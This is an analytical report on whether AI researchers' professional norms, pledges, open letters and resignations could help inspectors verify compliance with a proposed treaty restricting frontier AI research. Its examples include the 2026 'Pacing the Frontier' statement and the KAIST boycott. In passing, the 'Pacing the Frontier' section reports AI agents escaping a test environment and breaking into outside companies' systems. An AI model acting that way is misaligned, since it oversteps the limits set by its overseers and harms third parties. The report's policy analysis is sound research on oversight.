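# AI researchers' norms, pledges and protests as evidence of compliance with an AI treaty

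## Treaty verification and what researchers' conduct could tell inspectors

States that sign an arms control treaty seldom take one another's word that they will comply, so they agree on verification methods that can give each justified confidence that the others are keeping the rules. For nuclear weapons, these methods are largely physical. Inspectors measure uranium and plutonium at declared plants, satellites photograph missile bases, and about 300 sensor stations detect traces of test explosions. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest version of each system. An earlier, weaker system that concentrated on declared plants repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

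Some researchers now propose a treaty that would restrict AI development, including research into better AI methods. Inspectors can measure or photograph very little of that research. But research needs people, and AI researchers have sometimes caused problems for their employers by refusing assignments, signing pledges, protesting against contracts or resigning in public. Whether such conduct already restrains companies is a separate question from whether a treaty inspector could treat it as evidence that a developer is keeping or breaking the rules, and a case that supports a yes to one may have no bearing on the other.

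### What a treaty on AI research would forbid

No such treaty exists, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it. The treaty is meant to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until developers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition.

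Half of the draft concerns computer chips. It limits the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Several well-known models already exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

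The other half concerns research, because limits on chips alone would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would, in a little over four years, take 10^22 FLOP, the level below which no permission is required.

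The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers work on better AI chips and their manufacture, and methods for spreading training across many small sites, which would defeat the monitoring of large ones. Applied work such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis stays legal. A technical body would sort the restricted work into a "controlled" class, which could be monitored, and a "prohibited" class. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses the term *restricted research* only for the prohibited class, as this report does from here on.

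States would also have to stop anyone from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research, so even a seminar talk could be a violation. The technical body could change what is prohibited as the science changed. This matters for anyone hoping to learn from researchers' behaviour, because people can object to a breach only if they know what is currently prohibited.

### Why research is harder to observe than chips

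Advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that the leading factories depend on. Thousands of chips running together also use a conspicuous amount of electricity. An idea for a better training method leaves no comparable physical evidence until somebody tests it, and the test may be small.

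*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much hardware and computation each took to develop. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them. Scher judges that a cluster of that size, though larger than an ordinary consumer owns, is effectively undetectable. The draft agreement would require monitoring only from twice that size, so a good deal of past progress could have happened on unmonitored machines.

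Barnett's figure includes only published experiments, not the failures that came before them, and the sample covers pretraining (the first and longest phase of training) but not later refinement. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the total also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trends hold, the median innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. But scientists who were short of chips would presumably learn to use less computation.

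Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to push the frontier must eventually test at scale, where inspectors are more likely to notice. In its early stage, a *covert project*, one that inspectors may not know exists, could fit in an office. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose staff also wrote the draft agreement. Their finding that much of the research would be hard to catch is more credible because it is awkward for their own proposal.

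The small number of people who build leading AI models offers inspectors better prospects. By Scher and colleagues' count, the contributors named in the published reports on six leading models add up to 2,708, ranging from 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 to 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom they think a few hundred are critical. David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget.

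The groups outside the companies are much larger. Roughly 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI number in the millions or tens of millions. Scher roughly estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, and that group is the sensible meaning of "the researcher community" here. Members of these groups differ in what they can know. An employee may have seen the code, while someone who meets that employee once a year at a conference can notice little more than an absence or a change of subject.

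A small community is easier to keep track of, but it also means a covert project might need few recruits and so have few potential informants. Scher raises the worse possibility that AI systems will come to do most AI research themselves, perhaps within several years. A project that needed chips but hardly any staff would have almost nobody in a position to object.

### Scientists and citizens as inspectors

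The idea that people could help verify compliance in ways instruments cannot dates to 1946. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a workshop at Princeton University, traces it to an essay published that year by Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. Szilard wanted scientists and other citizens to monitor their own governments' compliance. *The TPNW and nuclear disarmament verification* (Philippe and Mian, 2022) quotes him calling them "the chief guardians of the arrangement".

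Other accounts start a decade later, in the late 1950s, when Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman independently proposed what became known as "inspection by the people". Bohn wanted every signatory to make it a crime under its own law to hide a violation from the inspectors. Szilard returned to the subject in 1961 in *The Voice of the Dolphins*, where he described a tax-free reward of one million dollars for informants. The accused government would pay the reward and get it back if the information proved false. He also imagined offices where an informant could walk in with his family, make a statement and receive asylum.

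Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, set out four conditions for such a scheme to work. Enough people must be willing to report violations. They must have a safe channel, and Portnoy thought the ordinary post would do if inspectors kept sending test letters through it. They must be likely to come across a violation and recognise it. The authority receiving the reports must be able to tell true ones from false. Portnoy expected willingness to be the hardest condition to secure and doubted that a legal duty would help much, since people caught between a treaty and their own government's wishes tend to do nothing.

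Portnoy's case for the scheme fits AI rather well. Satellites and seismometers can detect weapons at the testing and deployment stages, but research and development happens indoors, at centres with highly skilled workforces, where people can observe more than sensors can detect. Portnoy allowed for an exception under a total ban on nuclear arms, in which a small group of scientists and politicians might secretly put together three or four warheads without many others knowing. The scheme could miss a handful of AI researchers with eight chips for the same reason, since they resemble that group more than the workforce of a missile factory.

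The fullest version of the idea came from Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the wartime Manhattan Project who later co-founded the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) used the term for any non-technological monitoring of a treaty that involves the whole community or large parts of it. He argued that a verification system that is 90 to 95 per cent effective is good enough for most weapons. But in a world that has abolished nuclear weapons, a state that hid even a few could blackmail the rest, so other methods are needed to catch what the instruments miss.

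Rotblat's main remedy was "citizen's reporting", in which anyone who learned of a violation would tell an international authority. The treaty would oblige each state to make this "the right and the civic duty of the citizen" under national law. The law was meant to change the informant's moral position as well as the legal one, so that telling foreigners about a secret weapons programme would become an act of good citizenship instead of treason.

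Rotblat also proposed that scientists' organisations keep a register of colleagues with relevant skills and note when they changed workplace, changed what they published, or stopped publishing. Unexplained recruitment of young scientists would be another warning sign. Inspectors could then learn from researchers' conduct even if nobody reported a violation.

Rotblat's evidence that people would come forward was a 1958 poll. In six countries, at least half of those asked were willing to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons, and the share was 84 per cent among scientists and engineers against 69 per cent among everyone else. The poll is weak evidence because scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5 per cent of the samples, all six countries were democracies, and the question was hypothetical. It also concerned a weapon that nearly everybody feared, and there is no comparably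 widespread fear of a more efficient training algorithm.

Supporters tried to get the proposal into law when negotiations on a nuclear ban treaty opened in 2017. Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017), in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, urged the negotiators to include a "Rotblat clause" and argued that insiders would be especially valuable for exposing research and development. The negotiators did not agree to it. Philippe and Mian have since recommended, as a second-best option, that states disarming under the treaty put the clause into their own implementing laws. After more than seventy years of advocacy, no nuclear treaty has established this duty to report.

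The meaning of "societal verification" has changed. *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, defines the term as governments and international bodies drawing on satellite pictures, social media and outside experts. The definition expressly excludes asking citizens to become whistleblowers. The older sense, which included whistleblowing, is more useful for AI research because a satellite cannot photograph an algorithm. Scher's catalogue of 28 verification mechanisms includes whistleblower programmes and interviews, formal tools that also depend on people disclosing what they know.

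### Seven kinds of conduct

When researchers show disapproval, an inspector would have to ask who is acting, what they lose by it, and what new fact outsiders learn from it. Commentators tend to treat all such acts alike.

| Conduct | Who acts | What it costs them | What fact it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional norm: a shared expectation backed by approval and disapproval | Most members of a profession | Little for those who conform; standing and job offers for those who do not | None about any particular project |
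| Pledge: a public commitment about one's own future conduct | A person or an organisation | Almost nothing on the day; lost work or money later, if the signer keeps it | An intention |
| Open letter | Many signatories, often with different employers | Usually little, and less as the list grows | An opinion and the number who share it |
| Protest | Employees who stay in their jobs | A risk of discipline or dismissal | A dispute, and sometimes the project behind it |
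| Resignation | One employee, or a few | Salary, shares, and access to inside information | A departure, and the reason if the person gives one |
| Leak | An insider, usually anonymous | Dismissal or prosecution if the employer finds out who it was | A document or detail, often without its context |
| Whistleblowing | An insider who goes to someone able to act | The same risks, smaller where the law gives protection | Specific facts about wrongdoing |

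Protests, resignations, leaks and whistleblowing can overlap in practice. A protest can draw public attention to a contract, as Google employees' protest against the Pentagon's Project Maven did in 2018. A resignation letter may contain an allegation precise enough to count as whistleblowing. A leak can also be whistleblowing, but it need not concern wrongdoing, and its recipient may have no power to act.

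People who sacrifice more do not necessarily disclose more. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, revealed a great deal about Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986 and spent 18 years in prison. A researcher who gives up a fortune in shares and leaves without explanation also makes a large sacrifice. This is good evidence of strong feeling, but it gives an inspector no site to visit or file to request.

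### Checks and signals

A *check* is an act that changes how a developer behaves. A *signal* is an observation that is more or less likely if someone is breaking a rule than if everyone is keeping it. Either can easily occur without the other, as some invented cases show.

Researchers' conduct can check a developer or send inspectors a signal, and either can happen without the other. If an engineer privately tells her manager that she will not work on a banned training method, and nobody else at the company can do it, the project ends. She has checked the developer completely, but no outsider will ever hear of it. If a researcher at another company resigns and tells inspectors which building houses a secret project, he sends them a very strong signal. But if the company replaces him within a week and carries on, he has not checked it for the moment. A third researcher might sign an open letter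 repeating views she has held in public for years. If her employer ignores it and inspectors learn nothing new about the company, her signature is neither a check nor a signal.

Preventing violations and revealing them can work against each other. The more reliably researchers' private refusals stop violations, the fewer remain for anyone to reveal, and from outside the resulting silence looks the same as that of a company whose staff do not care. The two can also work together, because the prospect of disclosure can itself prevent violations. Portnoy thought deterrence might be the greatest benefit of inspection by the people, since a government that expects its own scientists to talk has a reason not to start a prohibited project. This effect is hard to demonstrate because it requires showing that a government would otherwise have started one.

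### How much a signal is worth

The standard measure of a signal's strength is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation if there is a violation divided by its probability if there is none. A ratio above one is evidence of a violation, and a ratio below one is evidence against it. An observation with a ratio of exactly one is not evidence either way, however dramatic it is.

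Bayes' rule gives the effect on an inspector's opinion. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 5 per cent becomes 1 to 19, one chance for and nineteen against:

odds of a violation after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose an inspector starts with odds of 1 to 19, or a 5 per cent probability, that a certain laboratory is hiding restricted research. Four senior researchers then resign within a month. The inspector guesses that this would happen 30 per cent of the time at a laboratory hiding such research and 10 per cent of the time at an innocent one, where people also quarrel, burn out and receive better offers. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14 per cent. That is nearly triple the starting probability, but the laboratory is still probably innocent. It would be reasonable for the inspector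 to request interviews at that point but premature to make an accusation.

The inspector would be wrong to multiply by a separate likelihood ratio for each of the four departures. That is valid only if the departures are independent of one another, both assuming guilt and assuming innocence, and colleagues who leave together to found a company are closer to one observation than to four.

Inspectors can easily underestimate how likely they are to see the same thing at an innocent laboratory. Portnoy found that the European Commission on Human Rights had received more than 4,600 applications from individuals and groups by 1970, and had rejected about 95 per cent as inadmissible without asking the accused government to comment. Some of the rejected complaints may have been true, but a body that invites reports should still expect to spend most of its time on ones that lead nowhere.

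Every pledge, protest and resignation by AI researchers so far took place without an AI treaty in force, so none occurred during a treaty violation. These cases can suggest how often researchers object to lawful work, which is a rough guide to the denominator of the ratio. An inspector would have to rely on analogy for the numerator, which depends on how researchers would behave inside a project that was breaking a treaty.

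## Professional norms among AI researchers

People who expect researchers to object to a treaty violation assume that the researchers would think it wrong and would expect their colleagues to agree. This kind of shared expectation is a *professional norm*, enforced by colleagues rather than by law. Researchers can protest or resign without such a norm, but inspectors could then hardly predict what would provoke them.

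An opinion can be widely shared without being a norm. A hundred researchers might each disapprove of a project but keep quiet because they believe the other ninety-nine are comfortable with it. A code of ethics does not necessarily reflect a norm either, because an organisation can publish one without changing how anybody behaves. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) notes that companies, governments and campaigners published dozens of sets of AI principles in about two years. A company rule does affect behaviour, since an employer can dismiss people who break it. But the employer can also repeal the rule, and it no longer binds anyone who leaves for a competitor.

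A norm can give inspectors evidence about compliance only if researchers know what it forbids, most of them accept it, and they react when somebody breaks it. A small example comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which in 2020 began to require a statement of each paper's possible effects on society. After taking advice from ethics reviewers, the organisers rejected four papers on ethical grounds. Outsiders could see that the conference had ethical limits and that other researchers were prepared to enforce them.

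### What researchers thought in 2019

Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about the norms they already held. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, they emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the field's two leading conferences, and 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities and had slightly weaker publication records. Very few respondents did their research in China, which would be one of the two main parties to an AI treaty.

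Each respondent saw two of three military uses of AI and rated other researchers' work on them from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Those who opposed the work then chose what they would do if their own organisation took it up.

| Military use | Average rating | Strongly opposed | Opponents who would do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | Under 1% |
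| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% | 4% |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 8% |

Researchers evidently objected to weapons that select and kill people without human control, rather than to military work as such, and their opposition to these weapons came close to being a norm. Three quarters of the opponents said they would avoid working on them. Across all respondents, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly. When asked about Google's decision to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon computer-vision project, after its employees protested in 2018, 59 per cent of respondents supported it and 9 per cent opposed it.

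These answers concern a hypothetical employer and probably overstate what people would do. The survey combined "resign or threaten to resign" in a single answer, although threatening to resign is much easier than resigning. The academics in the sample were also less likely than company staff ever to face the choice. About 3,000 Google employees signed the petition against Maven, so researchers and engineers will take the easier steps in large numbers. To find out whether they would take harder ones, such as resigning, somebody would have to follow the same people for years and see what they did when their employers accepted weapons work.

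Even if every respondent answered sincerely, their opposition might not affect a developer. The percentages imply that about a quarter of respondents did not oppose work on autonomous weapons. A developer could staff a project entirely from that quarter, and the other respondents would then neither stop the work nor be on the project to report it. Because employers choose whom they hire, the average view in the profession matters less for smaller projects.

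The results on publishing are more awkward for a treaty on research. Fifty-nine per cent agreed that institutions should review the ethical implications of risky work before publishing it. But 84 per cent thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22 per cent thought this about the trained model. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make it illegal to publish prohibited research, and for some kinds of work a high-level description might be all a competitor needed. Inspectors would then be asking researchers to treat sharing their methods as a violation, even though most of them considered it a duty.

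A treaty body might find AI researchers willing to talk to it. In a survey, researchers gave the United Nations an average trust score of 1.74 on AI, on a scale from 0 to 3, while the American public gave it 1.06. Researchers who worked in the United States gave the US military 0.73, half the public's score. Respondents who had been undergraduates in China trusted the Chinese government and military more than those who had studied in the United States did, so researchers in the two countries may not be equally willing to bypass their governments.

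Zhang and colleagues ran their survey in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, and opinion in the field can change quickly. In a similar survey in 2016, 47 per cent of researchers wanted AI safety to be given higher priority. In 2019, 68 per cent did, although Zhang and colleagues used a different definition of safety. They did not ask whether anyone should automate AI research.

### Opinion on automating AI research

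Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work of the people who build them. Each generation of systems could then help design a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. Some researchers expect this to cause an "intelligence explosion" too fast for humans to follow. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about this prospect for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and most of the rest were academics.

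Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed over whether governments or companies should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response when a developer crossed them. One interviewee explained that a precise limit, such as a test score, gradually stops reflecting the danger it stands for, while a vague one is impossible to measure. A researcher at a leading company predicted that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Almost all the interviewees favoured more transparency, such as a duty to report progress on automation.

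Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found many of the participants through personal contacts, and did not claim that they represented the field. The interviews are more useful as evidence of social pressure. Staff at the leading companies said that colleagues regularly discussed recursive self-improvement and that managers encouraged it. Academics described the opposite. One doctoral student thought that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher believed that academics feared for their funding. In universities, then, researchers disapproved of people who worried about automation rather than people who worked on it.

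That stigma may be fading. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known academics in the field, as co-authors alongside Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. But researchers can take a danger seriously and continue to work on its cause. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers cited by Fortune (2026), the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, and at 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. People in most professions would be expected to stop if they gave such an estimate, but the AI field has grown rapidly for several years despite it.

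Some researchers want their colleagues to take on new duties. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a paper for ICML 2026, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that diplomats cannot control military AI unless researchers help invent the means of verification. They would have little need to argue for this norm if most researchers already accepted it. The same conference also scheduled a workshop on AI with recursive self-improvement.

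### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Employees of AI developers made the largest public statement of concern about automated research. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies' systems, more than 1,100 employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone at once.

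The signers asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for a slowdown now, and none of them pledged to stop or refuse any work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

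By late that evening there were 1,134 signatures (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The total was 1,324 on 2 August (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), and Fortune was still reporting "more than 1,300" in September. About 86 per cent of the August signatories had therefore signed by the end of the first day, which suggests that the organisers had done most of their recruiting beforehand.

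*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the first day's list, contains 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. An outsider can check the names against other records, but has to trust the organisers that the anonymous signers exist and work for the employers listed. The American companies Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62) employed all but 18 of the signers. Many were researchers and engineers, including people who train OpenAI's new models, but some were recruiters and sales staff.

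The signers were a small part of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduced a calculation from that evening that compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. By that calculation, 9.8 per cent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI, and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. The share among senior technical people was much higher. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

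Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement the same day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 29 July that his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. For most staff at the two companies, signing therefore meant publicly agreeing with their employer. Signing still carried some risk, since some signers, including employees of both companies, asked for anonymity. But signing a statement that their employer also endorsed is poor evidence that employees would defy that employer.

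By then, OpenAI had also signed a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison dates that letter to 24 July and counts 235 companies supporting it. A company can consistently support both causes, but developers cannot recall a model after releasing its weights, so widespread release would make it harder to control the pace of frontier development. OpenAI could endorse both letters because neither required it to do anything.

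### The case for the statement and the case against

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the best argument for signing. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The hundred silent researchers lack this. Each knows her own opinion, and she learns from a public list that others share it and that they know this too, so she can raise the subject at work without seeming eccentric.

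How far this would help the companies themselves depends on their motives. If two companies would each gladly slow down as long as the other did, only doubt is holding them back, and a list that includes both chief scientists reduces that doubt. But Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. Common knowledge does not solve that problem, because each company would still gain by overtaking a rival that slowed down out of worry. The companies would need to be able to monitor one another and penalise cheating, which is roughly what the signers asked for.

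Mowshowitz thought the open letter, which he called the most important in years, was as explicit as it could be without losing important signers. They could support preparation without agreeing that it was time to slow down, and "pace" sounded milder than "pause". He conceded that one phrase, about addressing "emerging risks", was deliberately ambiguous. Because so many people can sign such a text, readers can learn less about a signer's views from a signature. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. A colleague signed but said she opposed stopping, and Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. The Decoder also concluded from the signers' comments that they disagreed with one another.

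Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was glad that the statement existed but found it "a far cry from real candor". He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge would kill everyone on it, the authorities would close the bridge, and its engineers would not begin by praising the commute. He wanted the signers to ask explicitly for an option to stop.

Other critics wondered why the signers needed a government at all. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, parodied them with "Please government, stop the very work I am doing", one of several reactions that The AI Daily Brief collected. The signers answer that one company's restraint would only let another take the lead. This is a reasonable defence of a company but a weaker one of an individual, who could decline one kind of work without stopping the company, and whose colleagues would learn more from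 that refusal than from a signature. Schulman wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

The policy analyst Adam Thierer objected when the two leading companies asked for limits on the whole sector, a request that critics read as an attempt to shut out competitors. In September, experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be courting the public and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). This suspicion is hard to test because a company would have endorsed the statement whether it was sincere or calculating. It applies less to junior employees, who would gain little from new barriers to entry.

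So far there is no sign that the statement restrained any developer. OpenAI paused some model training that summer, but in response to the break-in by its own agents. It continued scaling, and in early September it released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model. The following week, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted an essay in which Pachocki, the company's chief scientist and one of the signers, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

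The statement showed that hundreds of insiders, including those with the best view, took the automation of AI research seriously enough to say so together. That is valuable to a government deciding whether to negotiate a treaty, but it would be of little use to an inspector deciding which company to visit. The share of staff who signed was five times higher at Anthropic than at Google. Anthropic may have been closer to dangerous research, which alarmed its employees more, but it may also hire more cautious people, or its staff may have felt safer signing after their chief executive had. These explanations have different implications for whether a company is violating the treaty, so the likelihood ratio for a violation at either company is close to one.

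### Whether a norm against automated research exists

On this evidence, AI researchers share a concern about automated research but have no norm against it, and they have not agreed on what such a norm would forbid. Programmers have long used software to improve software, and one researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected the change to be gradual, with no single day when automation begins. Those who fear the outcome also do not agree that anyone should refuse the work, since even the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for the means to slow it later.

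The clearest evidence that AI researchers have no norm against automating their own work is how openly companies do it. In June 2026, Anthropic announced, as part of a warning, that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code. OpenAI has publicly made automated researchers one of its main priorities. People who break a norm usually hide it or make excuses, and neither company did. By contrast, most researchers said in 2019 that they would refuse to work on autonomous weapons, and thousands have signed a pledge to that effect.

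A norm against automation would cover only part of what a treaty would restrict, since the draft agreement also covers research that people do themselves. A researcher could sincerely sign *Pacing the Frontier* and then go back to improving a training method by hand. Her colleagues today would consider that good work, and it may earn her a promotion, even though it might be a serious violation under the treaty.

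Conferences could change professional norms faster than opinion surveys suggest, because they decide which work earns a researcher a reputation. If ICML refused papers on prohibited methods, as NeurIPS refused four papers in 2020, every author in the field would learn which methods were unacceptable within one submission cycle. Conferences would have no such influence over companies that keep their best methods secret, or over researchers who no longer need to publish.

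## Pledges not to build autonomous weapons and whether they were kept

A norm is easier to test once researchers have signed it as a written pledge. Before using a pledge as evidence, an inspector would need to know whom it binds, what they promised, how long the promise lasts and who could see them break it. If nobody can see a breach, the lack of reported breaches is no evidence that the signers kept their word.

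AI researchers published their first mass open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015. Some of the best-known signers of that letter and its successors now run companies or laboratories whose AI is sold to armed forces, so what they signed can be compared with what they did.

### Two letters and a pledge

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, hosts the three main documents. One of them, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" and has 34,378 signatures. The signers stated that most AI researchers "have no interest in building AI weapons", but they promised nothing about their own work, so a signer who later built such a weapon would not have broken a pledge. Most signers would never have had the chance to build one. By mid-January 2016, 3,037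 AI and robotics researchers had signed, alongside more than 17,000 other people, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

Two years later, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies in 26 countries wrote to the United Nations, according to the Future of Life Institute's press release *Killer robots* (2017). They included Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), they implored governments to prevent an arms race and offered technical advice, but they too made no commitment about their own products.

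The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is the only one of the three that binds the people who signed it. Since strong international laws did not yet exist, they promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, reported that more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed when the Institute announced the pledge in July 2018. By April 2026 the pledge had 5,218 signatures. The Institute lists about 260 organisations, a few of them twice.

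The pledge covers only lethal autonomous weapons, which Conn defines as weapons that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. This excludes drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. A signer could therefore write software that steers a drone, recognises a soldier and recommends a strike, as long as a human has to approve the strike. The pledge has no end date, and nobody is responsible for checking that signers keep it. Usually only a weapon's developers and users know whether it really waits for human approval.

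It is also not always clear whom a signature binds. DeepMind signed as an organisation, but its parent company, Google, did not. Many Google engineers signed as individuals. One entry on the list of organisations reads only "founder". Other signatories, such as the Sisters of St. Francis and the California Transhumanist Party, were never likely to be in a position to build autonomous weapons. They have very probably kept the pledge, and would have done so without signing it.

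### The KAIST boycott

A few months before the pledge, a much smaller group of researchers had threatened KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, over a centre for military AI that it opened on 20 February 2018 with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. The Korea Times (2018) reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part, and described AI weapons that could find and destroy targets without human control, such as armed quadcopters. In early March, Toby Walsh, a professor at the University of New South Wales, started asking KAIST what the centre would do.

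After getting no assurances, he and more than fifty other academics from 30 countries signed the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). They pledged to "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Zhi-Hua Zhou of Nanjing University in China.

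This commitment was better designed than the pledge that followed it. The signers named the acts they would refuse and the condition that would end the refusal, and anyone could have noticed a breach, such as a signer giving a lecture in Daejeon.

The threat became public on 4 April. In Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018), Shin said he was saddened and that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh replied that some questions remained because he had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects. The next day KAIST said it would keep working with Hanwha, according to Park's *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (2018), which lists the centre's four main tasks as a command system, navigation for unmanned submarines,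 pilot training and object tracking. Walsh nevertheless told the Taipei Times (2018) that the quick response was a success. By 9 April the signers had accepted Shin's guarantee and dropped the boycott, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

Whether the boycott restrained KAIST depends on what the university would otherwise have done. Shin maintained that it had never intended to build such weapons. If that was true, the boycott changed only a public statement. KAIST kept its partner, its centre and, as far as outsiders could tell, all four tasks. One of those tasks, object tracking, is useful for autonomous weapons but also for many systems that are not weapons.

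The assurance was also weak evidence of innocence. A university would have had reason to give it whether or not it planned to build autonomous weapons, because the signers had not asked to inspect anything. The statement's likelihood ratio is therefore close to one. The list of tasks was more informative, since an inspector could have asked to see each project, and the dispute drew attention to the list. But the centre had held an opening ceremony, and the researchers had learned of it from its own publicity, which KAIST later removed from its website. A covert project would not have publicized itself in this way.

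KAIST has since expanded its military research. In 2023 it was working with another Hanwha company on self-driving military vehicles, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*. The same newspaper's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate* reports that by July 2025 KAIST was running a centre for military swarms, whose projects included combat by mixed teams of people and machines, and had agreed to open another centre, for autonomous systems, with the missile maker LIG Nex1. This work doesn't necessarily break Shin's promise, because an unmanned vehicle may leave every decision to fire to a person, but someone would have to inspect the software to find out whether it does.

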